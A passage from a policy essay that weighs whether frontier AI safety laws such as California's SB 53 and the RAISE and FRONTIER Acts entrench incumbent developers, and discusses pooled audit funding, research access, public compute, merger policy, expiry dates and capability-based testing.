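| RAISE Act 2.0 | Yes | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Yes | No |

A government could avoid part of this conflict by using spending to decide whose models need testing and revenue to decide who pays for the tests. The laboratory with no revenue would then get full testing without a bill it couldn't afford.

### Who pays for the tests

Suppose a full audit costs $50 million per developer, and the market has four incumbents with $20 billion in revenue each and one entrant with $500 million. If each company pays for its own audit, the entrant spends a tenth of its revenue. If all five contribute to a common fund in proportion to revenue, the entrant pays about $1.6 million and each incumbent about $62 million.

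Paying auditors from a common fund also makes them more independent, as long as the regulator chooses them and no developer can cut off their pay. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose the auditor and could pay it. New York's shared charge funds the oversight office, not audits. The law calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether they depend on revenue, and an equal split would hurt the smallest covered company most.

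Even with pooled funding, an entrant loses time waiting for an auditor, and its engineers have to answer questions. If the fund attracts too few qualified auditors, the regulator needs a fair queue, since delay hurts entrants most.

### Remedies outside the rule itself

A legal right of research access would repair some of the damage entrenchment does to outside checks, even if no new developer entered the market. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A similar right for AI could give approved researchers deeper access to models and protect them from losing their accounts. It would not otherwise reduce the developers' power. Supporting hundreds of researchers could also add a fixed cost, so lawmakers might limit the duty to large developers or have a public laboratory host the work.

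Public computing would help people who have safety ideas but no money for chips. SB 53 provides for a 14-member group to design a public cluster called CalCompute, but that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. Even then, the group would just write a report, due by January 1, 2027, and dissolve. A modest cluster could support a lot of research on open-weight models but could not replace a lost competitor at the frontier. The state would also probably have to buy its chips from the same dominant supplier as everyone else.

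A safety rule can also entrench incumbents through acquisitions, because a developer that can't afford a new duty may sell itself to a company that can. A merger authority can block the sale to preserve a possible rival, but the developer would still lack the money to comply. Blocking all such sales would also discourage investors, who often fund start-ups partly in the hope of selling them. A narrower policy would stop the leading companies from buying developers near the frontier but allow other companies to do so. To be effective, it would have to cover hire-and-license deals like Nvidia's with Groq.

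An expiry date makes legislators look at a rule again before it has kept entrants out for decades. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would put a time limit on a different kind of AI provision, suspending state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the leading developers. However, temporary measures often outlast their original expiry dates. Congress set up federal support for terrorism insurance in 2002 as a three-year program and has extended it at least four times.

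If a legislature is deadlocked, a rule can also expire while people still need its protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. It would be safer to let only the exclusionary parts of a rule expire, such as a cap on the number of licences, and keep the duty to test. Expiry doesn't bring back a developer that has already closed, so the expiry date has to come while potential entrants still have staff and investors.

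### The small but dangerous developer

One objection to exempting small companies is that they can also build something dangerous. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They suggest a separate set of rules if only a few small companies have these abilities, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many do.

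Suppose, in the break-even example, that exempting small developers gives up 0.05 points of the rule's 0.2-point safety benefit, but the rule then raises the chance of a lasting oligopoly by 4 points instead of 10. If a lasting oligopoly still adds 2 points of risk, the rule with the exemption reduces the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 points, while the rule without it breaks even. The exemption is worth having unless it gives up more than 0.12 of the 0.2 points.

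Their share is likely to grow. If trailing developers can match today's frontier within months, an exemption that is sensible now could soon cover models as dangerous as those that prompted the rule. Regulators therefore need the power to lower thresholds as well as raise them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its thresholds. This protects entrants from a hostile regulator, but only Congress could extend the Act to a newly dangerous group of small developers. SB 53 requires yearly recommendations on its definitions, which could broaden or narrow them, but the recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts.

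Lawmakers could also regulate cheap copies of frontier models directly. The RAISE Act's original definition of a frontier model included models distilled from another frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to DLA Piper (2025). That definition would cover a small company that distills a model only if the law didn't also require high revenue.

A better trigger might be a model's abilities. A public body could give every new model above a low threshold a short, free test for a few dangerous abilities, and require the full precautions only if it found one. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding them brings more regulation. Having outsiders run the test would remove much of that problem. The test would still miss developers who hide their models or work in countries that don't cooperate, but a rule with no exemptions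 would miss them too.

### A convenient argument

The opposite complaint is that "entrenchment" can serve as an excuse for opposing any rule that costs money. This suspicion is fair, since companies of every size want to avoid expense, and the largest can present themselves as defenders of start-ups. OpenAI has endorsed independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but an incumbent's support for a rule doesn't show whether the rule would cause entrenchment.

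Critics of a safety rule should have to say which companies it would keep out and how much it would cost them. Suppose a rule directly cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but raises the chance of a lasting oligopoly by 1 point. The oligopoly would have to make catastrophe 20 points more likely to cancel the benefit. The entrenchment argument is therefore weak against laws such as SB 53, whose main duties, largely to publish and follow safety plans, fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. It is much stronger against a licensing agency that can reject a start-up's finished model.

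A government can also test the objection by offering to examine entrants' models first and to pay their compliance costs. Critics who were worried about entry should then object much less, so any who still object just as strongly probably have another reason for opposing the rule.
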